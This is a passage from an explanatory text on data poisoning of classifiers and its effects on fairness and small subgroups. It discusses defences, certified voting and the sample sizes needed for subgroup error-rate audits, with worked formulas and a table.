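Adding a fairness method doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *FR-Train* (2020), filtering the data before applying a fairness method sometimes lowered both accuracy and fairness on COMPAS and the Adult census data. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes an attack on fairness that evades SEVER because the poisoned points lie close to genuine data. The paper's defence looks for anomalies separately within each subgroup of each class, and removes a suspicious set only if retraining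 without it improves accuracy and fairness on clean data. Comparing minority members with one another should also make them look less unusual, but it requires group labels.

Other harms to minorities are plausible but have only been inferred. A small verified set may contain nobody from a rare group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, 20 randomly chosen clean examples will miss it 82% of the time. Han and colleagues found that leaving the balance of classes in the verified set to chance raised the number of genuine images removed from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. Missing demographic groups could have a similar effect, but the researchers did not test this.

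Certified voting may also protect small groups less well. If a group has 100 training examples and the owner trains 250 models, about two thirds of the models are trained on no examples from the group. Their votes on the group are likely to be less reliable, which would leave a smaller margin for an attacker to overcome. Average accuracy can conceal this, since certified accuracy can be 60% over a whole test set and zero for a group that makes up 1% of it. Because the guarantee applies to each input separately, an owner with group labels can calculate certified accuracy for each group.

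### How many people an audit needs

An audit by subgroup doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. The owner measures the classifier's error rate on members of the subgroup with trusted labels and compares it with the rate expected without poisoning. Suppose the expected rate is p₀ = 10% and the owner wants to detect a rise to p₁ = 20%. With 95% confidence, meaning a false-alarm risk of 5%, and a 90% chance of detecting the rise, the number of members needed is approximately

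n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The first constant sets the risk of a false alarm, and the second sets the risk of missing a real rise. Here n = (0.493 + 0.513)² / 0.01, which rounds up to 102. The owner should raise the alarm at 16 or more errors.

An owner who tests 50 unaffected groups this way has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent. Limiting the risk for each group to 0.1% keeps the overall risk below 5% and changes the first constant to 3.090.

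| Rise in error rate | Members needed, one group | Members needed per group, 50 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 15% | 67 | 128 |
| 10% to 20% | 102 | 208 |
| 20% to 30% | 156 | 333 |
| 30% to 40% | 191 | 418 |

Groups that already have high error rates need the largest samples. An ordinary test set rarely has enough members of a small group. With 20 members, an audit at the same confidence level would detect a rise from 10% to 20% only 37% of the time. To find 102 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, the owner would have to draw about 10,200 people at random, so it is better to seek them out. Severe attacks are much easier to detect. If poisoning raises the error rate from 10% to 60%, seven members are enough for a 90% chance of detection, with an alarm at three or more errors.

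These numbers assume that the owner already knows the expected error rate. If the owner must estimate it by testing an earlier, trusted model on different people, they need about 217 subgroup members per model to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. Testing both models on the same people usually requires fewer. For example, 117 people are enough if only the earlier model classifies 12% of them correctly and only the new model classifies another 2% correctly.

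An audit can also miss an attack that targets only part of a group. If an attack raises the error rate by 50 percentage points in a cluster that makes up a fifth of an audited group, the group's error rate rises by only 10 points. An owner could instead cluster the trusted data, as attackers do when they choose a target, and audit every cluster. For 100 clusters with an expected error rate of 10%, detecting a 10-point rise at the same overall confidence would take about 225 labelled members per cluster, or 22,500 in total, which is more than twice the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.
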